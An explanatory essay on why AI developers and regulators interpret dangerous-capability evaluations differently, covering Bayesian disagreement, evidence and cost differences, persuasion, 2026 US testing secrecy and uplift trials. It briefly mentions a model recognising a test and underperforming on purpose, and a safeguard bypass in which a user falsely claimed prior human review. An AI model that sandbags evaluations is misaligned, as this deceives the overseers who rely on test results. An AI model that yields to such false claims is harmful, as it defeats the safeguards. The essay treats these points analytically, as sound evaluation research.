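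The Federal Reserve study has much finer data, with price and volume for every minute from April 2001 to September 2014. Volume often jumped after announcements that hardly moved the price. Bollerslev and colleagues also compared the jumps in volume with the jumps in volatility, which is how much the price fluctuates. In Kandel and Pearson's model, a 1% larger jump in volatility should come with a jump in volume that is 1% larger if everyone interprets the news alike, and less than 1% larger if they don't. The figure for Federal Reserve announcements was 0.66%. The fitted line also implies that volume would roughly double after an announcement that left volatility unchanged.

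Bollerslev and colleagues acknowledge that the 1% benchmark depends on some convenient mathematical assumptions, so they also tested a looser prediction, that the link between volume and volatility should weaken when people disagree more. The link was weaker when professional forecasters disagreed more, when economic uncertainty was higher, and when the Federal Reserve's statement was gloomier. They found a similar pattern for uncertainty and forecasters' disagreement in US government bonds. Private information seems unlikely to explain all this, since few people have inside knowledge of the whole stock market or of what the central bank is about to announce.

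However, private information can also make traders disagree more after public news. *The more we know on the fundamental, the less we agree* (Kondor, 2011) models traders who have private information and plan to sell at different times. Someone who will sell next week cares less about what a company is worth than about what others will pay for it then. Public news can settle what the company is worth and still leave traders further apart on what others will pay. So heavy trading at a steady price is good evidence that traders disagree after public news, but weaker evidence that they disagree because they interpret the news differently.

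### How much of the disagreement comes from interpretation

In *Why Don't We Agree?*, Cookson and Niessner (2020) tried to measure the two sources separately. They used StockTwits, a social network where investors post short messages about shares and can mark them as bullish or bearish. Users state their investment approach when they join. Fundamental investors, for instance, study a company's accounts, while technical investors study charts of past prices. Cookson and Niessner treated disagreement between people with different approaches as mostly due to differences in interpretation, and disagreement between people with the same approach as mostly due to differences in information.

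Disagreement within approaches and disagreement between them each accounted for about half of the total. An earlier draft, Cookson and Niessner (2016), put the share between approaches at 47.7%, based on 1,448,736 messages by 11,876 users about 100 companies. But a typical increase in disagreement within approaches was associated with a rise in abnormal trading volume four times as large as the rise for a typical increase between approaches. Cookson and Niessner concluded that differences in information matter more for trading, which counts against explaining most trade by differences in interpretation.

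How far this counts against the finance explanation depends on how well the division separates information from interpretation. Cookson and Niessner checked that users follow the approach they claim. Fundamental investors write about earnings per share and cash, and technical investors write about charts. In the draft they also found that fundamental investors did not start posting about earnings announcements sooner than the others, so no group seemed to be getting the news first. But the method would count it as a difference in information when two fundamental investors read the same accounts and disagree about what they mean, and as a difference in interpretation when a chartist disagrees with a fundamental investor because only one of them has read the accounts. StockTwits users also aren't typical of the market, since only about a fifth call themselves professionals. *Investor Disagreement*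 (Cookson and Niessner, 2023) extends the data to 2021 and finds that the link between disagreement and volume still holds.

A natural experiment also shows that information matters. American companies moved their official filings onto EDGAR, a public online system, in stages. *Testing Disagreement Models* (Chang, Hsiao and colleagues, 2022) used this staggered timetable and found that investors disagreed less when a company's filings became easier to get. If all disagreement had come from people reading the same documents differently, easier access would have made little difference.

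Markets therefore provide good evidence that people, including professionals whose forecasts are on record, interpret the same news differently, but no evidence that this is the main reason they disagree. We also can't assume that the even split on StockTwits holds for AI developers and regulators.

### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

The belief part of Kandel and Pearson's model needs only Bayes' rule, so it applies equally to regulators and investors. The trading part does not apply to evaluation, which has nothing like a market.

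Dangerous capability evaluations have no market price. Traders can infer from a price roughly what everyone else thinks, and the volume of trade gives researchers a public record of how much people disagree. After an evaluation, outsiders see only a few decisions and some statements. If an AI company releases a model, they can't tell from the release whether the company put the model's danger at 10 or at 49. Researchers also can't run the volume test on half a dozen developers and government bodies that each make a few decisions a year.

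The forecast test would apply better to capability evaluations. If readers wrote down an estimate before and after each result, a researcher could look for pairs who moved in opposite directions, as when the developer went from 45 to 40 and the regulator from 45 to 57.5. Two readers who started with the same estimate, saw only the same result and interpreted it the same way could not move in opposite directions. But few readers write such estimates down, and fewer publish them.

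Investors also make money by being right. A trader who keeps misjudging company announcements loses money to those who judge them better, and has a strong reason to find out why. Nobody pays a regulator for estimating a model's danger correctly, and a developer earns revenue from a release whether or not its estimate was sound, so poor likelihood models probably last longer in AI evaluation than in finance. A stated opinion about a test is also weaker evidence of what someone believes than a trade is, because the person risks little by stating it.

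Investors usually find out whether they read the news correctly, because a company that announces a good quarter has to report the next one, and analysts can compare their forecasts with the result. But a severe attack using an AI model may never happen, even if the model could have assisted one, and if the regulator restricts the model, nobody learns what would have happened on general release. The developer can keep believing that the test overstates danger by 25 points, and the regulator can keep believing that it understates danger by 10, without either seeing an outcome that proves them wrong.

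Evaluation disputes are also more bitter than disagreements between investors. Two investors who disagree can both act on their beliefs, since one can buy and the other can sell. A developer and a regulator have to share a single decision about whether the public gets the model, so at least one of them has to accept what it considers a mistake.

### Whether rational people can disagree in this way

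Perhaps people shouldn't disagree like this, even if they do. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) objects that economists take people's priors as given and never ask what those people believe about where their priors came from. The objection applies to likelihood models because they are part of the prior in Aumann's wide sense.

Suppose the regulator's staff realise they would have thought the test overstated danger if they had worked for the developer, and that people end up in one job or the other for reasons unrelated to the test's quality. Their opinion then reflects their careers and is not evidence about the test, so they have no more reason to trust it than to trust the developer's. Hanson argues that Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. To keep disagreeing, Hanson writes, each must believe that their own prior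 came from a process "substantially better at tracking truth".

If the developer and the regulator accepted this and split the difference, they would both expect the test to overstate danger by 7.5 points, arrive at 48.75, and release the model. But a compromise needn't be closer to the truth. Mailath and Samuelson show that when people reason from different models, the belief a correct model would give often lies outside the range of their opinions.

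Hanson's paper has had little influence. Twelve years after it came out, Hanson counted eight rejections before publication and 17 citations since, in the blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. Another blog post, *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, restates the requirement as a rule that people should treat the facts about how they came to exist as evidence, and calls the argument interesting but "not clearly right".

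Morris had defended personal priors a decade earlier in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995). In the standard theory of rational choice, which the statistician Leonard Savage developed, a person's tastes and probabilities both come from their own preferences among gambles. Morris asks why economists let tastes differ between people but insist that probabilities be shared. Sensible people also disagree in public all the time, and a theory that makes this impossible will fail to explain much of what happens in the world.

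This shows that rationality, as economists usually define it, does not require common priors. It is less help in deciding whether to release a model, because beliefs about a test can be mistaken in a way that a taste for coffee can't. The developer may be wrong that the test overstates danger by 25 points, and the regulator may be wrong that it understates danger. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, a paper inspired by Morris, sets out to show that dropping the common prior assumption does not mean people may believe anything they like.

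Mailath and Samuelson take a position between the two. They let people differ in which facts their models include, but require them to agree about the probabilities of whatever their models have in common. In their simplest example, an event happens only if two independent conditions both hold, and each has a 50% chance. Someone with a complete model who learns about the second condition will move from 25% to either 50% or zero. Someone whose model includes only the first condition will stay at 25% after the same news. That person has the frequencies right and could have learned them from an unlimited record of past cases. Similarly, a reader who thinks laboratory skill is all that a novice lacks to make a biological weapon will learn little from a written virology test, however well the AI model does.

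Hanson's demand is easier to meet for people like this, because they can usually say where their models came from. The developer may have watched novices using an earlier AI model struggle in a laboratory, and the regulator may have seen attackers get far more out of a system than its testers did. Each can reasonably think that its own experience is the better guide. But that experience is also evidence, and if the two shared all of it and then agreed, this would show that their likelihood models had differed because their evidence did.

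## Other explanations: different evidence, costs of error and interests

A developer and a regulator can disagree about a model even if they interpret the test in the same way. They may have different evidence, face different consequences if they are wrong, or have different interests. Each explanation implies that something different would end the dispute.

### Different evidence

Developers know much more about their own tests than they publish. They know what data they trained the model on, how many attempts the testers made and which runs they discarded. They can also read the full transcripts, which may show that a model with a high score had found the answers online. Governments have their own evidence. An intelligence agency may know which criminal groups are trying to use AI models and what skills those groups lack.

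Suppose a developer and a regulator both start with a 10% probability that a model is dangerous, and agree that its published cyber score has a likelihood ratio of 3. The developer has also read the transcripts, which have a ratio of 1/3 because they suggest that the model took a shortcut. The regulator has instead seen an intelligence report, which has a ratio of 4, about a gang that lacks only the skill the model showed. If they shared this evidence, they would agree on both ratios.

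| Evidence seen | Odds of danger | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score and transcripts (developer) | 1/9 × 3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | 10% |
| Score and intelligence report (regulator) | 1/9 × 3 × 4 = 4/3 | 57% |
| Everything | 1/9 × 3 × 1/3 × 4 = 4/9 | 31% |

The last row assumes that the transcripts and the report have no bearing on each other beyond what they show about danger. If both would restrict the model above 25%, they disagree at first but agree once they have pooled the evidence, and neither has to change their mind about how tests work. No other explanation predicts that pooling alone would produce agreement.

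Different evidence doesn't easily explain long public disputes. Aumann's theorem implies that readers with a common prior can't keep disagreeing once they fully know each other's estimates. The developer should take the regulator's 57% as a sign that the regulator has evidence it hasn't seen, even if the regulator can't share that evidence. But a developer who suspects a political motive will doubt that the estimate is honest and discount it, so secret evidence is most likely to prolong a dispute where trust is already low.

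### The secrecy measures of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, American officials had access to much of the evidence that developers had. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May, some of them on unreleased models. Developers sometimes gave it versions with weaker safeguards so that it could look for national security risks. Earlier work with Anthropic had shown that a user could get past the company's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed something, and Anthropic fixed the problem.

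The White House executive order of 2 June gave officials a way to see more evidence, but lets them decide how much to share in return. Under the order, the government shares assessments from its classified cyber benchmark with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. According to Gizmodo's summary of the article, they included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", arguing that published findings help outside researchers and show businesses which Chinese models are unsafe.

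The halt was not total, since NIST published the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. But Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, and even assessments of those may have become less complete. In August Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained to the Commerce Department about reports that CAISI no longer included findings on content manipulation, calling this a critical gap (Khanna, 2026). By November the centre had no permanent leader and about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had also asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which worried critics who want the centre to be independent.

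The rules for testing are also partly secret. The threshold at which a model comes under the order is classified. The rest of the framework is not, but a White House official said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Only participating companies would get the details (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). People briefed on White House meetings said that the framework covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and does not clearly define the term (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Fortune (2026) pointed out that outsiders also don't know which "trusted partners" get early access.

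Some of this secrecy is justified because a detailed public benchmark for hacking would help attackers judge and improve their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* acknowledges. But if the whole process is confidential, customers and smaller developers can't tell whether officials apply the rules consistently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had at least commented on a draft. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain publicly how it would decide that a model was a national security risk, with a classified annex if necessary.

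Britain's access to American models also became uncertain. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, the second time in a month that it had not submitted a model, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A senior official said the aim of the request was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The administration reversed the request within weeks, according to an October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

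All this makes it more likely that developers, officials and outsiders are working from different evidence. It also makes the difference harder to prove, because an official can claim to have decisive secret evidence when the evidence is weak. One check is to show the evidence to people at the company who have security clearances. If the secret evidence explains the dispute, they should move towards the government's view while their colleagues without clearances do not.

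### How different evidence can look like different interpretation

A long dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate shows how easily a difference in evidence can be mistaken for a difference in interpretation. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that it was "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". Both had reviewed the science on the same chemical, so they could appear to have interpreted the same studies differently.

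In 2019 the agricultural economist Charles Benbrook compared the studies that the EPA and IARC used to judge whether glyphosate damages DNA. The EPA relied mostly on unpublished studies that manufacturers had commissioned for regulators, while IARC relied mostly on published, peer-reviewed ones. Nearly all of the manufacturers' tests found no damage, but most of the tests IARC used found damage.

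The agencies had also asked different questions. The EPA concentrated on glyphosate alone and on the amounts people typically eat. IARC gave more weight to tests of commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients, and also considered workers with much higher exposure. Its classification concerns whether a substance can cause cancer at all, not how likely it is to do so at an ordinary dose.

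Pooling the studies would still have left some disagreement. IARC gave considerable weight to three studies of exposed people that the EPA largely discounted, which looks like a difference of interpretation. The choice of studies also partly reflects a difference of interpretation. IARC uses public studies because outsiders can check them, while a regulator may prefer manufacturers' studies because they follow standard protocols. Interests also matter, since manufacturers paid for most of the reassuring tests and Benbrook has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate. An AI regulator has to make a similar choice about which evidence to use when a developer offers unpublished tests of its own model.

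### Different costs of error

Two readers who have the same evidence and agree on the probability of danger may still make different decisions, because they may weigh the two possible errors differently. One error is to restrict a harmless model, which deprives people of a useful tool, and the other is to release a dangerous model, which somebody may use in an attack.

Write *R* for the cost of a needless restriction, *M* for the cost of a missed danger, and *p* for the probability that the model is dangerous. Restricting is a mistake only if the model is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × R. Releasing is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × M. The reader should restrict if releasing has the higher expected cost:

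p × M > (1 − p) × R

Adding p × R to both sides gives p × (R + M) > R. The action threshold is therefore:

action threshold = R ÷ (R + M)

Suppose that a regulator and a developer both put the probability of danger at 20%. The regulator thinks a missed danger is nine times as bad as a needless restriction, so it restricts a model when the probability of danger is above 10%. If a needless restriction counts as a loss of 1 and a missed danger as a loss of 9, the expected loss is 0.8 for restricting this model and 1.8 for releasing it, so the regulator restricts it. The developer thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, which gives a threshold of 50%, and releases it. Only the ratio between the losses matters, so the regulator and the developer don't need to measure them in the same units.

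Much of the public argument over AI testing is about these costs. An earlier draft of the June order reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model instead of 30, and industry representatives objected that this would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. They could object to the delay without disputing how dangerous any model is. The costs of a restriction also extend beyond the developer. The five senators warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push businesses and governments towards Chinese ones.

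The threshold also depends on the restriction being considered. Suppose a needless 90-day delay does 3 units of harm, a needless 30-day delay does 1 and a missed danger does 9. If either review would catch the danger, the threshold is 25% for the 90-day delay and 10% for the 30-day delay. Someone who puts the probability of danger at 20% should therefore accept the shorter review and reject the longer one. Two people might seem to disagree about whether a model is dangerous because they have different restrictions in mind, such as a month's delay and a ban.

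If the two sides differ only in how seriously they take each kind of error, they should give the same probability of danger when asked, and sharing more evidence should not reliably bring them together. The same side should also be stricter every time. If the regulator restricts a model above a 10% probability of danger and the developer above 50%, they disagree whenever their shared probability lies between those figures, and the regulator is always the one that restricts. If the developer ever wants to hold back a model that the regulator would release, either the seriousness they assign to the errors has changed or the disagreement has another cause. Those judgements might well change, because a government that wants a model for its own cyber defence may think restricting it would be very harmful.

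Few developers or agencies publish how harmful they consider each kind of error. The classified American threshold is a level of capability, not a probability of danger, but whoever set it had to judge both what the test shows and which mistake would be worse. A company that learns only that its model is above the threshold can't tell which of these judgements it disagrees with.

### Interests

People can protect an interest crudely, by hiding a bad result or lying about it, but they can also do so by shaping how others interpret data that everyone has seen. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study a persuader who cannot change the data but can propose an interpretation, in the form of a likelihood model, after seeing them. The audience compares the interpretations it has heard and adopts the one that makes the observed data most probable, given its prior.

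In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor wants to know the chance that a sixth will succeed and initially considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible. If the same rate applied to all five companies, the investor should give the sixth a 4/7 chance of success, or 57%. The entrepreneur proposes instead that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. This raises the estimate to 4/5, or 80%.

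The investor then checks which story fits the record better. If a single success rate *θ* applies throughout, the probability of two failures followed by three successes is the average of (1 − θ)² × θ³ over all possible rates, which is 1/60, or 1.7%. If a new rate applies after the second company, the probability is the average of (1 − θ)² times the average of θ³, which is 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3%. The entrepreneur's story fits five times as well, so the investor believes it, even though the rate never changed in this example. The investor did not account for the entrepreneur choosing where to divide the record after seeing where the failures were.

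By the same rule, an audience that judges interpretations of the virology benchmark by fit will side with the developer after a pass, whether or not the developer is right. The developer and the regulator both started at a 10% probability of danger, but a pass had a probability of 63% under the developer's interpretation and 18% under the regulator's.

Interpretations that fit the evidence very well are less useful to persuaders because they don't change people's minds much. Someone might argue that every modern model passes such benchmarks, dangerous or not. This gives the pass a probability of 100%, so no rival interpretation can fit better, but it leaves the audience at 10%. That suits a company that only wants people to stay calm. Anthropic offered this kind of interpretation in the Fable 5 dispute when it argued that all safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, though that doesn't make the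 argument false.

Raising the alarm is harder. Bayes' rule can also take this form:

posterior = prior × P(result, if dangerous) ÷ P(result)

The probability of the result if the model is dangerous can't be more than 1, so the posterior can't be more than the prior divided by P(result). Suppose the audience's own interpretation gives a pass a probability of 50%. The audience will adopt an alarming interpretation only if it gives the pass at least that probability, so such an interpretation can raise their estimate of danger from 10% to at most 20%, which is below the 25% at which both readers in the example would restrict. Schwartzstein and Sunderam make the same point about basketball, where nobody can pass off one successful free throw as proof that a player is the next LeBron James, because successful free throws are common and players like James are rare.

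The rule therefore helps whoever wants the audience to keep its existing opinion. This will often be the company before any incident, but it will be the official who wants restrictions after a frightening attack, when most people already believe models are dangerous. If the two compete for the same audience, both tend to offer interpretations that make the result unsurprising, so the audience learns little from the test.

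#### Whether people fall for it

*Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) tested the theory in an experiment on financial advice. Advisors and investors saw ten years of successes and failures for an imaginary company that had changed its chief executive once. The advisor told the investor when the change had happened and how likely success was before and after it, and the investor then estimated the chance of success in the coming year. Some advisors earned more if the investor was optimistic, some if the investor was pessimistic, and some if the investor was accurate.

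Investors moved in the direction their advisor wanted, even when they knew the advisor had seen exactly the same data. Advisors who wanted to mislead also adjusted the rest of their story, such as the date of the change, to fit the record better. When investors had to choose between an advisor's story and the true process, they chose the advisor's story 49% of the time. None of the three protections Barron and Fries tried brought the average investor closer to the truth.

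Regulators should be harder to fool than the investors, who didn't know which kind of advisor they had, because everybody knows that a developer wants to sell its model. Government testers can also form their own interpretations, which the audience in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model cannot. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) considers a more sceptical audience, which accepts a causal story only if the data rule out every alternative. Few evaluation results could satisfy such an audience, so a regulator this sceptical may avoid accepting a bad interpretation but still lack a good one.

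#### What interests predict for companies and officials

If interests drive its reading of a test, a company that wants to release a model would probably blame the test when the score is alarming and trust it when the score is reassuring. A reader in Kandel and Pearson's model who thinks that a test overstates danger by 25 points would instead subtract 25 from every score, including the low ones. Interests are the better explanation if a company corrects scores only when doing so suits it, or corrects its own models' scores but not a rival's.

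A company's interests aren't always obvious. Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck told SecureWorld that taking part in government testing signals responsibility but also stimulates demand in a security market driven by fear. A developer that sells defensive tools may gain from an alarming result. Explaining a dispute by interests therefore requires identifying the interest before looking at the interpretation, because otherwise the explanation will fit any interpretation.

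Officials' careers, rivalries and political loyalties may also affect how they read evaluation results. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal described the June order as a win for Bessent and Cairncross, and some officials thought it gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. An official in such a contest has reason to read results in whatever way makes their own agency look necessary. If these interests do affect officials' judgment, they would probably treat the same result more harshly when it comes from a company they dislike.

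The pattern of publication could also reflect interests. An administration that wants American AI to look strong would publish the weak scores of Chinese models and keep quiet about American ones, which is roughly what happened over the summer. But officials who thought it risky to reveal what the best American models can do would have done the same.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam also predict that persuaders do better when they can give each audience a different interpretation in private. If a company told safety officials that a benchmark result meant little and told customers that it proved the model's skill, the contrast would be strong evidence that the company's interests shaped its interpretations, but closed briefings make such contrasts harder to find.

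Interests can affect decisions even if everyone agrees what the result means. Suppose that a needless restriction does the public 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 9, so that a model should be restricted if the probability that it is dangerous is above 10%. For a company that bears all the harm of the restriction but only 1 of the 9 units from a missed danger, the threshold is 50%. For an official who would take all the blame for an attack but bears only a tenth of the harm of a restriction, it is about 1%. The company will therefore restrict fewer models than the public would want, and the official will restrict more.

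### Telling the explanations apart

A dispute can have several causes, and one cause can produce another. For example, a company's interests may lead its staff to believe sincerely that a test overstates danger, and years of reading classified reports may shape an agency's idea of what attackers can do. Differences in evidence are worth examining first, because two readers can't usefully compare their interpretations of a result if one of them is also drawing on evidence the other hasn't seen.

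Nobody can carry out these comparisons perfectly, but partial versions are possible. A reviewer with a security clearance can look at both sides' evidence, and each side can write down how likely it thinks danger is and how bad it thinks each kind of error would be. Both sides can also commit to interpretations of the results before the test. Committing in advance would not remove every effect of interests, since Aina's *Tailored Stories* studies how a persuader can influence an audience by supplying interpretations before knowing what the audience will observe.

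| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Would the two sides agree if each saw all of the other's evidence? | They disagreed because they had different evidence. | At least part of the dispute has another cause. |
| With the same evidence, would they agree if both used the same costs for the two mistakes? | They disagreed about which mistake is worse. | They still disagree about how probable the danger is. |
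| Would they have agreed, before the test, on what each possible result would mean? | At least one side changed its interpretation after seeing the result, which points to interests. | They have different likelihood models, though interests may have shaped them. |
| Would each side interpret the result in the same way if the model belonged to another company? | Interests are a less likely explanation. | Interests are a likely explanation, unless the companies' models or safeguards differ in a relevant way. |

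## What a low score or a null result shows

A model can score low on a dangerous capability evaluation because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to elicit it. The score looks the same either way, so readers have to judge how likely a dangerous model is to score low on that test. In the virology example, the developer and the regulator both put this probability at 10%, which is why a low score would have reassured them both.

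A developer and a regulator could easily disagree about what a low score shows. Suppose both think a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and both would restrict it if that chance were above 25%. The model scores low on a hacking test, as both would expect of 90% of harmless models. The developer trusts its testers and thinks only 10% of dangerous models would score that low. Its odds that the model is dangerous fall from 3/7 to 3/7 × 0.1/0.9 = 1/21, a probability of about 5%. The regulator thinks the testers barely tried, and that 80% of dangerous models would have scored just as low. Its odds fall only to 3/7 × 0.8/0.9 = 8/21, a probability of about 28%, so it still wants the model restricted.

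### How much depends on the testers

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. Its researchers concluded that current models did poorly and weren't likely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), from Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, thought Meta had made the tests unrealistically hard. That June they ran some of them differently. In one set, the model has to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an attacker feed a program more data than it has room for. Meta had shown the model the program's source code and asked for an answer without any written reasoning. Glazunov and Brand let the model reason in writing, gave it a debugger and a Python interpreter, and let it correct itself when an attack failed. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which had scored 5% in Meta's paper, scored 100% with ten attempts.

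They also reran Meta's version, which shows where the gain came from. With Meta's prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2% on one attempt and 20% across twenty. With the new set-up, it scored 71% on one attempt, so the tools and the room to think mattered more than the extra attempts. Small details mattered too. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, went from 26% to as much as 72% when Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find a flaw and exploit it.

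The 5% score greatly understated what GPT-4 Turbo could do on these tests, but anyone who believed it was not necessarily wrong about the danger. Glazunov and Brand thought models needed substantial progress before they could make much difference to a security researcher's daily work. Every test contains a flaw and a known way to reach it, whereas much of the real work is deciding where to look. Meta's conclusion may well have been right at the time, even though its scores were poor evidence for it.

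Google DeepMind had a similar experience in 2025 with RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, on which a good human-written solution scores 1. It first reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 0.15 on single attempts. It then recalculated the score by METR's method, which credits the best of several attempts, and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, reports 0.73 for the same model. Google still concluded that the model had not reached the capability threshold. It gave no score at which that conclusion would have changed, so a reader who had found 0.15 reassuring could not tell whether 0.73 should worry them.

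Whether to count one attempt or several depends on the danger. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. An attacker trying to crash a program can make ten attempts in an afternoon and see at once which one worked. A novice trying to grow a virus may lose weeks on each failure without finding out which step went wrong, so the single-attempt rate is closer to the success that person would have with the model.

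Both cases are old, and companies now report more. Google DeepMind publishes full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards. Anthropic reports METR's outside testing alongside its own in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, credits Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming, but criticises companies' frameworks for sometimes still lacking numerical thresholds. A low score could also come from a model that recognises a test and underperforms on purpose, which better tools and more attempts would not prevent.

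### How often a trial misses a real effect

In a human uplift trial, chance can also hide an effect. A trial's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and power is low when few participants succeed.

Imagine 150 novices in two groups of 75. Without AI 6% of them would succeed, and with AI 12% would, so the model really does double the success rate. On average 4.5 people succeed in one group and 9 in the other, and luck can easily shift either number by two or three. The usual measure of this luck is the standard error of the difference between the two rates:

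standard error = √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 75 + 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 75) ≈ 0.046

Researchers conventionally call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If they are looking only for an improvement, the observed difference has to be at least 1.645 standard errors, or 7.6 percentage points. The true difference is only 6 points, so the result is significant only if chance raises the observed difference by at least 0.35 standard errors, which happens 36% of the time. The other 64% of the time, the researchers report no significant effect even though the model doubles the success rate. To reduce the chance of missing the effect to 10%, they would need about 385 people in each group.

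The same 150 people would be enough if more of them succeeded. The planners of the laboratory trial described below expected 18.8% of novices to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. The table shows how a null result should change the estimate of a reader who initially gave the effect in question a 30% chance of being real and otherwise expected no effect.

| Success without and with AI | Chance that 150 people miss it | Likelihood ratio of a null result | The reader's 30% becomes |
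|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% and 40.4% | 9% | 0.09 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.1 | 4% |
| 6% and 12% | 64% | 0.64 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.67 | 22% |

"No significant effect" is therefore strong evidence in one case and weak evidence in the other.

### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

An early dispute of this kind concerned GPT-4, a model that is now obsolete. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) tested whether GPT-4 helped people find information for making a biological weapon. The study included 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also used GPT-4. The experts' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing a pathogen to releasing it. Specialists then marked the answers out of ten without knowing which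 had been written with AI help.

GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. Bloomberg, as quoted by Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, reported this as a finding that GPT-4 posed at most a slight risk.

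Marcus thought the same numbers should leave people "more worried than comforted". He objected first to the statistics. Researchers who run many tests will find something significant by luck, so OpenAI had applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.5%. Marcus argued that the correction is meant for researchers who are looking for any effect at all, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. OpenAI had admitted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction.

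Marcus had a good case on this point, but his other evidence is weaker. He noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen only once in 32 times if each task were a separate coin toss. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the stronger experts happened to be assigned to the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to do better on all five. He also pointed out that on one task, formulation, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached OpenAI's level of concern, against 1 of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference and five of the 50 experts were going to reach that level anyway, random assignment would still put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group 17% of the time. Formulation was also one of ten comparisons he could have chosen, counting the students, and the correction is meant to guard against that kind of selection.

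OpenAI and Marcus agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. OpenAI wrote that its sample could reveal only very large effects, and that standard statistical tests are designed to limit false alarms, even though a missed danger may do far more harm. In the example with 150 novices, raising the accepted false alarm rate from 5% to 20% would cut the miss rate from 64% to 33%. OpenAI also admitted that nobody knew how many extra points would mean a meaningful increase in risk. Marcus thought that even one malicious expert getting "over the hump" would be a very big deal, so a small average gain was enough to alarm him. That part of his argument rests on the harm a missed danger could do, and doesn't depend on which statistical test is right.

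Others doubted OpenAI's conclusion for different reasons. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought it might be overstated, along with a similar conclusion from the RAND Corporation, whose researchers had studied only the planning of an attack. Semafor quoted Gizmodo's suggestion that OpenAI was under pressure from policymakers and wanted to ease people's concerns.

### Active Site's laboratory trial

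The GPT-4 study tested only what people could write down. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site tested what novices could do at a laboratory bench, in the 153-person trial mentioned earlier (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The novices, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with no protocols and no teacher. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers off. The work stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus they produced was harmless.

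The main measure, fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four participants with AI and five without it completed all three.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
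| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

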